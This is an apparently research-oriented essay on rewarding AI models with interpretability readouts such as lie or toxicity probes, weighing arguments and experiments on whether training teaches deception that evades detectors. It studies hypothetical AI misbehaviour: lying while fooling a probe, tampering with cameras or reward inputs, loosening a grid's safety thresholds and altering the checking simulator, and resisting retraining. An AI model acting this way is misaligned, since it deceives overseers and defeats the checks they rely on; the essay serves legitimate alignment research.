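According to MIRI's list, a developer who optimizes against a detector of unaligned thoughts is optimizing partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Yudkowsky concludes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has since turned this into a rule against all training on interpretability.

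Suppose that out of 100 answers, 90 are honest, 9 are deceptive and set off the detector, and 1 is deceptive but does not. Training that removes the 9 and leaves the rest in proportion cuts deception from 10 percent of answers to 1.1 percent, but the detector catches none of the deception that remains. If undetected deception also earns more reward than honesty on the task itself, it will become more common. If each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5, it will make up 39 percent of answers after ten rounds, and the detector will still flag none of it.

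Yudkowsky doesn't say how large the two parts are, and most of the practical dispute is about their size. The harmful part may be negligible if the detector can pick up nearly all the bad thoughts a model can have and honesty does just as well on the task. It will be large if evasion is common, easy to learn, or highly rewarded. He expects evasion to be highly rewarded in very capable systems, but his argument as stated allows for training that does more good than harm.

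### Turner's objections

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects a premise common in such arguments, that a system trained by reward will try to get reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Turner sees no good reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce agents like this. He describes reward as a number the algorithm uses to strengthen whichever computations led to the rewarded output. A model rewarded for true answers might acquire a habit of checking facts without caring about the probe. In 2023 he added that he meant algorithms like PPO, which adjust the policy directly from sampled outputs without a learned model of the environment.

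If this is right, a readout reward might work even if it is sometimes wrong. Training could strengthen the steps that lead from what the model represents as true to what it writes, and the model might stay honest even where the readout would reward a lie. It would then rarely write the outputs that the readout overrates.

The writer Gwern disputes how far Turner's claim extends, and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The clearest candidates are agents that predict the reward of different plans and carry out the best one. Turner's 2023 note leaves these agents out.

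None of the four premises requires a model that wants reward. In best-of-n sampling, the developer does the selecting, and the model need not know that the readout exists. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under PPO, the kind of algorithm Turner had in mind, in policies they considered incapable of strategy. Turner's objection counts against the prediction that a trained model will plot to raise its score, but not against the statistical argument, which requires only an algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

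Turner's account does give a reason to doubt that training can reach the errors. An algorithm like PPO can strengthen only what the policy actually writes, so an evasive plan that never occurs is never rewarded. Steven Byrnes, who defends one form of training on internals in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), explains in a footnote why this offers limited protection. If a plan to deceive without setting off the alarm happens to occur once, the reward makes it more likely to occur again. A plan that only partly evades the alarm may also get a slightly higher reward than other plans, and training can then move towards full evasion in small steps. In the table's example, best-of-n has to find the overrated plan in a single draw, but training could approach it through a series of plans that are each slightly overrated.

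Turner's second objection is that an agent with values of its own, unlike the SmartVault, can evaluate its plans without searching for the one it would rate highest. Someone who cares about a friend may misjudge what would help, but they don't search every conceivable plan for the one they would rate highest. They would also reject a drug that made them believe the friend was happy, because they care about the friend and not about the belief.

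This is a good answer to the claim that an agent's values must be flawless before it can be safe. But it helps a developer who uses a readout as the reward only after training has produced an agent with such values. Until then, the training algorithm raises a score that contains errors, whether or not doing so helps the friend.

### Limits on optimization

The last premise suggests optimizing less. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If ordinary bad plans in the table's example score 0.5, good plans 0.94, and overrated plans 0.99, then with β = 0.1, ordinary bad plans fall from 10 percent of the total to 0.14 percent, while overrated plans rise only from 0.01 to 0.02 percent. With β = 0.01, almost no ordinary bad plans remain, but 1.6 percent of plans are overrated.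 With β = 0.005, 71 percent are. A moderate penalty therefore gives most of the benefit, because overrated plans start out rare and score only slightly higher than good ones.

The penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original, whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They cautioned that this finding might depend on their settings. Their formula also suggests that periodically training a new reward model on new labels would help. If a and b stay the same each time, doing this k times over a total distance d adds b·d·log k to the gold reward.

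Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue on theoretical grounds that some limit is unavoidable. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. In one of their examples, an AI runs the software of a power grid and its score depends on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator that was supposed to catch such changes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random could hardly get a change accepted and would do little harm.

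Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the developer's real preferences that the score must contain for the average outcome to be acceptable. Suppose an acceptable average is 0.5 and maximizing an unrelated score would yield close to nothing (0.01 in the theorem's terms). Suppose also that even a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome with a probability of at most one in a million, averaged over the environments it might face. The score must then contain at least 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two outcomes supplies at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger and impossible to meet in practice.

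The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one from another. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argues that the requirement stays very large. But the case for using a readout rests on the hope that a trained network already has a concept such as "the diamond is safe" that covers situations nobody has labelled. If it does, a few labels might be enough to pick out that concept, and the independence assumption would be badly wrong. If the labels pick out a similar but different concept instead, the extra information in the network doesn't help.

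Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law, for agents held back from full maximization. Under a mild condition, however little information about the developer's preferences is available, some combination of score and optimization strength does better than no optimization. The proof doesn't tell a developer how to find that strength. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had the gold reward to compare with. A developer who rewards a model for facts that people can't check has no gold reward, and the readout's own score doesn't reveal the peak because it rises both before and after it.

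## Rewarding a belief and rewarding a fact

Suppose a readout's score always equals the model's credence that the diamond is safe, meaning the probability the model assigns to that claim. The developer would still be rewarding a belief about the diamond, and an AI might find a way to raise its credence without protecting the diamond. Whether it can depends on how the belief forms and on what training can change.

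### Why a coherent reasoner can't plan to fool itself

Let H be the claim that the diamond is safe at the end of the day, and let a be the action taken by the AI that runs the SmartVault. After acting, the AI observes some evidence e and updates its credence to P(H | e, a). Before acting, it can work out the average credence it will end up with:

E[P(H | e, a) | a] = Σ P(e | a) · P(H | e, a) = Σ P(H, e | a) = P(H | a)

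The sums run over all the evidence the AI might observe, and the steps use only the definition of conditional probability. To get a high credence, the AI must therefore choose the action it already believes is most likely to keep the diamond safe.

Suppose the diamond has a 0.9 chance of being safe if the AI guards it, and a 0.2 chance if the AI neglects the doors and plays a recording into the camera instead. If the AI guards the diamond, the video shows it 90 percent of the time, which raises the AI's credence that the diamond is safe to 1. Otherwise the video shows an empty pedestal, which lowers that credence to 0, so the average is 0.9. If the AI tampers with the camera, the video always shows a diamond, but the AI remembers playing the recording, so its credence stays at 0.2.

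Suppose the readout takes its credence from a part of the AI that receives only the video. This part learned from 90 earlier days. The AI guarded on 89 of them and tampered on one. On average, the video would show a diamond on 81.1 of the 90 days, and the diamond would be safe on 80.3 of those 81.1. This part therefore gives a credence of 0.99 whenever the video shows a diamond.

| | Guarding | Tampering |
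| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average credence if the AI remembers its action | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average credence from the video alone | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The video-only credence was accurate on average over the 90 days. It becomes inaccurate because it does not distinguish between the two actions, and an AI rewarded by it will tamper every day. The diamond will then be safe on 20 percent of days, while the credence stays at 0.99.

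The identity is about averages, so it covers only rewards proportional to credence. Suppose the AI instead receives a reward of 1 if its credence is at least 0.85, and 0 otherwise. If it guards the diamond and watches the video, it earns the reward 90 percent of the time. If it guards the diamond and switches the camera off, its credence stays at 0.9 and it always earns the reward. A threshold this low can therefore teach the AI to avoid evidence that the diamond is gone. With a threshold of 0.95, switching the camera off would earn nothing, so the AI would have a reason to watch the video.

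P(H | a) can also be wrong to begin with. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns to predict sequences from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. When the model then picks a box itself, it treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that the prize is inside. The paper calls this a delusion, since the real chance is 0.5. The identity holds here, but a reward for believing in the prize would be the same whichever box the model opened.

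*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) demonstrates a similar error in a game with a padlock whose 15-bit code was partly fixed and partly random. A model that had learned from experts who knew the code set the fixed bits correctly, guessed the others, and acted as if it had solved the game. Further training on its own play reduced the problem, presumably because that play included its wrong guesses.

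### The delusion box

An agent may tamper even if it understands exactly what it is doing. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. As part of each action, the agent writes the box a program that can replace the environment's signals with any others.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing and r̄ the average reward it would get without using it. Using the box gives at least p on average, and not using it gives at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

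p > 1/(2 − r̄)

For an agent that already earns 0.9 on average, this threshold is 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is sure enough.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. The first pursues a goal defined by its observations, and uses the box if faking those observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. The second is rewarded for predicting its observations, and uses the box to make them predictable. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments, not full proofs.

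Even if the reinforcement-learning agent knows that its reward comes from the box, it can still cheat, because its reward depends on what it observes and not on what it believes about the world.

### Rewards computed from a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead. He noticed that when his dogs were out of sight, he cared about them by consulting his mental picture of them resting in the kitchen. He would avoid a delusion that made this picture inaccurate. His agent likewise learns a model of its environment and computes its utility from the states in that model. The model has to include the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent could not use it to predict that some actions block its view.

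In Hibbard's main example, three hidden on-off variables follow a fixed cycle, except that one of them has a 1 percent chance at each step of taking the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations, which gives it a delusion box. Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model won't overwrite them, because it would lose track of the random changes and its guesses would get worse.

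The proof depends on the agent being rewarded for correct guesses, which require information. An AI rewarded in proportion to its credence that the diamond is safe can have a high credence without information, so it has a reason to keep its camera working only if the video helps it guard the diamond. Even in Hibbard's setting, an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would gain nothing from further observations.

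Hibbard gives two examples and doesn't claim a general theorem. His method also requires designers to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. A utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the learned model contains something that matches John Smith and his health. This is the same problem as finding "the diamond is safe" in a trained network. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

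Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine when a reward based on beliefs removes the incentive to tamper. They distinguish tampering with the reward function itself, such as rewriting its code, from tampering with its input. In their example of input tampering, an agent on a grid earns reward for diamonds it observes in a goal area, and can cover its camera lens with fake ones. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the lens also deprives the agent of information it may need. With separate cameras, the agent could cover the reward function's camera and still see through its own.

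A reward based on the agent's beliefs could prevent this, but only if those beliefs track the real diamonds. Training a model to predict observations encourages such tracking only if a future observation could reveal the diamonds. In the grid, adding a fifth fake removes all the others, so remembering what is behind them improves the model's predictions. If an AI permanently tampered with a camera and nobody ever checked the vault, tracking the diamonds would no longer improve its predictions.

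The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model may encode 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the reward function reads the first number as the AI's probability that the diamond is safe. With the first encoding, guarding gets a reward of 0.9 and tampering gets 0.2. If the AI switches to the second encoding, guarding gets 0.1 and tampering gets 0.8, so the reward favours tampering even though the AI's beliefs about the diamond haven't changed.

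Such a switch could result from further training or from the agent's own tampering. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's incentives depend on how it plans. If it expects its later choices to depend on its later model, it may have a reason to protect its present model from changes, including retraining. If it plans as though all its later choices will depend on its present model, it has no reason to influence the model. This result assumes a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. It concerns only the agent's incentives, and developers can still change the model by training it.

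### Training a model to believe good news

A training algorithm is not a reasoner choosing its next action, so the identity doesn't restrict what it does to a belief. Suppose a model's credence that the diamond is safe is q, and the true chance is p. Suppose also that training both penalises inaccurate predictions and rewards a high credence, with weight λ. It then minimises

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) − λq

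Without the reward, the minimum is at q = p, which is the most accurate belief. With λ = 1, the minimum moves to q = √p.

| Weight of the reward | Credence after guarding | Credence after tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| λ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| λ = 5 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

In every row, the readout matches the model's credence exactly. But with λ = 5, the model has come to believe that tampering usually leaves the diamond safe, and guarding earns only slightly more reward than tampering. The prediction penalty limits this distortion only if the training data eventually show what happened to the diamond. Otherwise, nothing stops the credence from rising to 1.

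The calculation assumes that the reward can change the weights that produce the belief, but Steven Byrnes argues that in the human brain it mostly can't.

### Compassion as a reward for beliefs

People feel better when they believe that a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward circuits must respond to particular activations in a learned model of the world. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* therefore treats compassion as a working example of a readout reward. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training language models on such a reward in the obvious way is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless readouts become good enough to detect every bad thought.

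Byrnes's *Social drives 1* uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain would have such a reward. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider out of view. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns to predict the reaction from other thoughts, and that this prediction triggers a real penalty when the person merely believes a spider is near. He hypothesizes that compassion works similarly, starting from innate reactions to people who are physically present.

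*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* gives a simpler explanation of empathy. A brain that learns to predict its own rewards from its internal states will make similar predictions for similar states, including those that represent someone else's pain. Byrnes's spider argument gives a reason to doubt that this would last: if another person's pain never led to a real penalty, the brain would learn to distinguish it from its own.

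Byrnes thinks such a reward can work in people because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. Beliefs change to make better predictions, and reward changes desires. He models desires, with some simplification, as a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan seems. Someone distressed by a friend's illness therefore has a strong motive to help, but the distress doesn't directly teach them that the friend is well. This corresponds to λ = 0 in the table above for the weights that store the belief.

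A comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes two ways learning could still weaken compassion. It could shift the concept "she feels pain" away from the activations that trigger the reaction, or stop other thoughts from leading to that concept. Regular contact with real people should prevent the shift by continually correcting the trigger. If so, someone who saw no human face for months might lose the reaction, much as a probe might fail without new labels.

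People often keep the unwelcome thought from arising. They look away from suffering, or come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person. They also invent reasons why the sufferer is fine. The identity implies that looking away should not change what a person expects to believe. It probably brings relief because the reward responds to what they are thinking about at the moment, not to everything they believe. Inventing reasons does change the belief, and it works best on people who forget they were looking for comfort.

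Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He explains this attention by other drives, including the pleasure of being seen as compassionate and the anxiety that keeps attention on bad news. Human compassion is evidence that a reward for beliefs can produce real help over a lifetime, but in people other motives partly make up for the reward's failures.

Byrnes originally wrote that his arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the readout's accuracy. On 13 February 2026 he called this claim oversimplified, in the earlier footnote about plans that happen to evade the alarm. He maintains that reward would not directly create such a plan if the model's beliefs did not already contain it. He also accepts that the approach might not work at all.

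### Splitting a language model

Byrnes calls the separation of beliefs and desires a huge difference between brains and language models. Reinforcement learning on a language model normally updates weights that also store the model's knowledge, so rewarding a belief may change it.

One commenter suggested that compassion may also be robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many things, which gives the brain good reason to keep it. Byrnes replied that the model can stay accurate while its link to the reward weakens. For example, he suggested that some autistic adults may find their reactions to things like eye contact overwhelming and learn to avoid triggering them, but still understand perfectly well when someone is angry.

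Another commenter proposed gradient routing, a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Training normally works backwards from a network's output, passing back a signal used to calculate how each weight should change. Gradient routing, described in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), multiplies this signal by chosen numbers at selected points in the network. A 1 lets the signal through, a 0 blocks it, and the numbers can differ between training examples. The network still computes its output as usual. To imitate Byrnes's picture of the brain, a developer would let prediction errors update the part that stores beliefs and block the reward's signal before it reached that part.

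In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that, in 13 of its layers, the word "California" could update only the weights that write to one entry of the activation vector. That entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted updates from those words. They call this effect absorption, and it suggests that developers could isolate a broad topic without labelling every example of it.

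Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing on reinforcement learning, in a small grid with a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, but the reward function could identify only some of the squares, and the agent could tell which ones. Standard training gave a reward of −1 for an identified ghost and +1 for any other square that ended the episode. The agent learned to avoid ghosts when the reward function could identify them and to head for nearby ghosts when it couldn't. With gradient routing, training on an identified square updated only the matching one of two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. They then used the diamond module alone. With 5 percent of squares identified, it performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

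This shows that routing can prevent an agent from exploiting gaps in its supervision, at least in a toy setting. But the modules separated two labelled kinds of behaviour, and nobody has comparable labels for which of a language model's weights hold beliefs and which hold desires. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports an attempt to separate cheating from honest work without labels, using a small set of extra weights initialised to absorb what the model learned about cheating. This suppressed about 63 percent of the cheating, while earlier methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

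The commenter who proposed gradient routing was unsure whether language models have separate weights for beliefs and desires, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable. They also asked whether the reward might still undermine the readout indirectly. If the part that holds desires were a large network, it could learn which actions mislead the part that holds beliefs, and the reward would reinforce those actions. This is less of a risk in Byrnes's simplified model, because its desires are only a linear function of its beliefs.

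## How a reward reaches the representation

Training on a readout can change a policy's answers or the way it encodes them, depending partly on how the training algorithm uses the score. Some algorithms calculate how each weight affects the score of a given answer, then change the weights to raise that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning skips this calculation and only makes high-scoring answers more likely.

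### The two terms of the gradient

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a policy with weights θ gives the answer y, and let R_θ(y) be the score that the readout computes from the policy's activations for that answer. R has the subscript θ because a change in the weights can change the score even when the answer stays the same. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · R_θ(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. To raise J, an algorithm needs its gradient ∇J, a list of how fast J changes with each weight. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule of calculus gives

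∇J = Σ R_θ(y) · ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) · ∇R_θ(y)

There are far too many possible answers to add up. But ∇π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y), which turns both sums into averages over answers that the policy itself writes:

∇J = E[R_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)]

An algorithm can estimate both averages from a sample of answers. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) generalized this formula to computations that mix random choices with deterministic steps.

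The average on the left can be called the output term. For each answer, ∇log π_θ(y) is the change in the weights that makes that answer more likely, and the score only sets the size of the change. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, describe this as reinforcing the samples that did well. Training with the output term alone puts indirect pressure on the representation.

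The average on the right, the encoding term, is the direct effect of the weights on the score. The algorithm computes it by passing the gradient back through the readout into the activations, and from there into the weights that produce them, which puts direct pressure on the representation. For the toy probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1), the gradient at a false statement with activations (0.5, 1) is 0.2 × (2, −1). This is the exact direction to move the activations to raise the false statement's score.

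Suppose a model answers a question with either a true statement, whose activations (2, 0) score 0.95, or this false one, which scores 0.27. The false statement earns an extra 0.5 because users like to hear it, which brings its total reward to 0.77, so the true statement still earns more. The model has only two weights. One sets the chance of giving the true answer, which starts at 50 percent. The other adds some amount to the first entry of the false statement's activations and doesn't affect what the model says.

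| | Chance of the true answer | Probe's score for the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 0.27 |
| After 100 steps with the output term only | 93% | 0.27 |
| After 100 steps with both terms | 2% | over 0.99 |

With both terms, the false statement's score rises so quickly that after two steps (each of size 1) its total reward is 0.96. Lying now earns more reward than telling the truth, so the rest of the training makes the model lie. The algorithm works correctly in both runs. In this example, a lie with a high probe score earns the most reward, and the encoding term leads training to it.

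### Why reinforcement learning leaves out the encoding term

When a person or a program scores an answer, the score doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the encoding term is zero. Standard policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, treat every reward as if it came from such a source. If a developer uses a probe's score as the reward, the software normally applies a stop-gradient, which treats the score as a constant when calculating gradients.

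The KL penalty also depends on the policy's weights, so developers face the same choice with it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) reports that some developers include the penalty in the reward, which keeps only the output term, while others put it in the loss, which keeps only the encoding term. The simplest estimate of the penalty is log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y), where π_ref is the reference model. Its encoding term is E[∇log π_θ(y)], which is always zero because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Putting this estimate in the reward therefore loses nothing, while putting it in the loss gives a penalty with no effect on average.

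Shah and colleagues trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training was stable when they put the simple estimate in the reward, but became unstable at several strengths of the penalty when they put the same estimate in the loss. They also tried a more complicated estimate, for which neither term is zero, and training collapsed when they put it in the reward.

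Nothing about a probe's score makes its encoding term cancel, so a policy-gradient algorithm that treats the score as a constant doesn't follow the gradient of the average score. It ignores one of the two ways to raise that average. This would be a defect if the developer wanted the highest possible score, but it may be an advantage if the developer wants true answers, as in the toy model.

### The rotation argument

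In the toy model, the weight for the encoding had no effect on the model's answers, so the output term did not change it. Real networks can also be changed in ways that don't affect their answers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, from which most probes take their activations. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by one weight matrix and writes its result back through another.

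Choose any rotation Q. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation Qᵀ. Each activation vector x then becomes xQ, but a layer with reading weights W still computes

xQ · QᵀW = xW

so every output stays the same. Transformers also rescale the stream between layers, commonly by dividing each vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this result and used it to compress language models. The other common rescaling method subtracts an average as well, and they showed how to convert such models to a form in which the result holds. The rotation must be the same everywhere. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, notes that the token embeddings, all the layers and the output layer have to share it.

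A quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (y, −x) does this to the two statements from before:

| Statement | Activations | Probe's score | Activations after the turn | Same probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | (2, 0) | 0.95 | (0, −2) | 0.73 |
| False | (0.5, 1) | 0.27 | (1, −0.5) | 0.82 |

Suppose the next layer computes 3x − y, which is 6 for the true statement and 0.5 for the false one. After the turn, the next layer gets the same two results with the weights (−1, −3), so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But the probe now ranks the false statement above the true one. Nothing is lost from the activations, because a probe with the weights (−1, −2) would give the original scores.

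Now let the rotation begin gradually, and let d be the direction in which the weights start to move. Every answer keeps the same probability along the way, so

∇log π_θ(y) · d = 0 for every answer y

The output term is a weighted average of these gradients, so it is also perpendicular to d, whatever scores the readout gives. An algorithm that uses only this term does not favor one rotation of the stream over another. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the general rule that, if a change to the weights leaves the loss unchanged, gradient training in very small steps moves the weights perpendicular to that change. The same reasoning applies to other changes that preserve the outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists several, such as reordering the units in a layer.

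The encoding term is different because turning the toy activations by five degrees raises the false statement's score from 0.27 to 0.31, so direct pressure favours the turn. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it compares only output probabilities. Direct pressure can therefore re-encode a concept without incurring the penalty, whereas any change to the model's answers is penalised. An activation vector with 1,152 entries has about 663,000 independent directions of rotation, so there are many ways to re-encode a concept.

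If training doesn't favour any particular rotation, separately trained models should end up with different ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports this for small transformers of up to 70 million parameters. The models computed the same function, but their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. McCann estimated the rotation between two models from a single batch of activations and used it to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This is one preprint by an independent researcher, and it does not measure how far an encoding moves when a developer trains an existing model further.

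### What the rotation argument leaves open

The argument describes the gradient, but training takes finite steps. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) treats ordinary gradient descent as an approximation to a smooth path, and quantities that stay constant along the path can change slightly from step to step. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, departs further from this path because it divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. For example, a steady gradient of (3, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −3), but Adam's step would be roughly proportional to (1, 1), which isn't perpendicular to (1, −3).

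Rotations therefore do affect training with Adam. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's weights, trains it, and reverses the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that individual entries of the residual stream in trained models are special in a way the theory doesn't predict, and tentatively attributes this to Adam. Adam can thus change the encoding even under indirect pressure. But it uses only the gradient it receives, which doesn't include a rotation's effect on the probe's score, so there is no reason to expect the change to favour the probe's mistakes.

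Shared weights are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the argument. The toy model had separate weights for its answers and its encoding, whereas in a real network most weights affect both. Write g for the output term and k for the encoding term. A small training step of size η along g changes the average score by about

η · (g·g + g·k)

The product g·g is the gain from giving different answers, and it is never negative. The product g·k is the change in score from encoding the same answers differently. Indirect pressure doesn't optimize this change, which can be positive or negative. The rotation argument shows only that pure rotations contribute nothing to it. A stop-gradient at the probe is weaker than the gradient routing Cloud and colleagues used to protect chosen weights, because the reward can still update the weights that produce the activations.

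The size of this side effect probably varies between concepts. Palit and colleagues' results suggest that Gemma-2-2B's encoding of truth is more closely tied to its output than its encoding of toxicity is. If so, training a model to answer more truthfully would disturb a truthfulness probe more often than training it against toxicity would disturb a toxicity probe. Nobody seems to have tested this.

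Representation drift is a change in how a model encodes a concept that occurs as a side effect of training. Any further training can cause it, even without a readout in the training loop. When the reward comes from a readout, drift can also make behaviour worse. If drift happens to raise the readout's scores for some bad answers, the reward for those answers rises too, and the output term makes them more common.

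### Bad answers that the readout misses

Indirect pressure can go wrong even if the encoding doesn't change. In the first section's table of four new statements, the probe scored one false statement 0.73 and one true statement 0.62. A policy choosing between these two will learn to give the false one, even if all the activations stay the same. The rotation argument doesn't rule out errors that the probe already makes.

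Training can exploit rarer mistakes too, because reward reinforces any evasive answer that happens to occur, as Byrnes pointed out. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie that scores highly and also gets extra reward on the task, a run that samples 1,000 answers per step will produce about ten such lies in its first hundred steps, even before reinforcement makes them more common.

Critics of indirect pressure add that, although it leads the policy to exploit a probe more slowly than a gradient would, it is also slower to remove the lies that the probe catches. In the meantime the policy keeps producing variations of those lies, and some may escape detection. A short experiment could then make the method look safer than it is.

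Reinforcement can also change how a model encodes bad answers in general. Suppose a lie probe reacts only when the model has recalled the truth. On some questions the model gives a false answer without recalling the truth, and these answers get a high reward. Training strengthens the weights that produced them, and because the model uses the same weights on other questions, it may stop recalling the truth there too. False answers to those questions would then score high where they used to score low, even though no gradient passed through the probe. This is consistent with the rotation argument, because the weight change also altered some of the model's answers.

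A model that reasons in writing could also learn to write a passage that keeps the probe from flagging a later lie, for instance by treating the question as fiction. This could work because the model's activations at each token depend on the text before it. The passage is part of the output, so indirect pressure can reinforce it like any other text.

How fast this happens in practice is unknown. The February 2026 forum post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* defends research on such methods and lists among the open questions how much harder a probe is to break without a gradient through it. In the discussion below the post, one participant finds a probe less concerning when developers use it only as a reward, though they accept that training could still break it. Another expects the reward to be worse, reasoning that a gradient through one probe mostly spoils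 that probe, while reinforcement learning would teach the model to avoid setting off many probes at once.

Developers have in the past trained on scores from ordinary reward models, which are basically linear probes on the last layer of a language model, without any obvious harm to interpretability. The discussion also includes this as a reason for optimism, but a reward model is normally a separate network that stays fixed while the policy trains, which weakens the comparison.

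### An experiment on toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz applied both kinds of pressure to the same model, Gemma-3-1B, in October 2025. For direct pressure, they fine-tuned it to predict 10,000 online comments and added a penalty:

loss = prediction loss + λ × probe's toxicity score

The probe stayed fixed, λ was 1, and the gradient passed through the probe into the model. The idea was that developers might use such a penalty to train a model on unfiltered internet text without making it toxic. Because the comments came from a dataset, the model could not lower the penalty by writing something else. The penalty therefore had no output term and acted only on how the model encoded the comments.

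They applied indirect pressure by training on the pairs described earlier, each containing the replies that the probe scored most and least toxic out of five. Training used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. Its loss depends on the weights only through output probabilities, so the rotation argument applies to it too. For comparison, they also trained on pairs chosen by the text classifier that had supplied the probe's labels.

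After each run, the researchers counted toxic replies to 100 new prompts. Before training, the count was 22 or 23. They also measured the AUC of the probes used in training and of new probes fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies out of 100 | AUC of training probes | AUC of retrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Comments, penalty from one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.973 |
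| Comments, penalty from ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Pairs chosen by the text classifier | 11 | none used | 0.770 |
| Pairs chosen by one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Pairs chosen by ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.992 |

Direct pressure damaged the training probes only slightly, and retrained probes did as well as they did without the penalty. This agrees with the guess that a gradient through a probe mostly damages that probe. Toxicity seems readable from many directions at once. Ten probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted to different sets of replies had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Wehner and Fritz also think training lowered all the scores but mostly kept their order, which would leave the AUC almost unchanged.

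But the penalty did little to reduce toxicity. Toxic replies fell from 38 to 35 on 100 prompts, which is well within chance. In a separate test of ways to combine ten probes, raising λ to as much as 1,000 brought no steady improvement, and between 32 and 42 percent of replies were still toxic. The two parts of the loss conflicted, because the model had to predict toxic comments while lowering its toxicity score. The damage to the probes may have been mild because the penalty had only a weak effect on the model.

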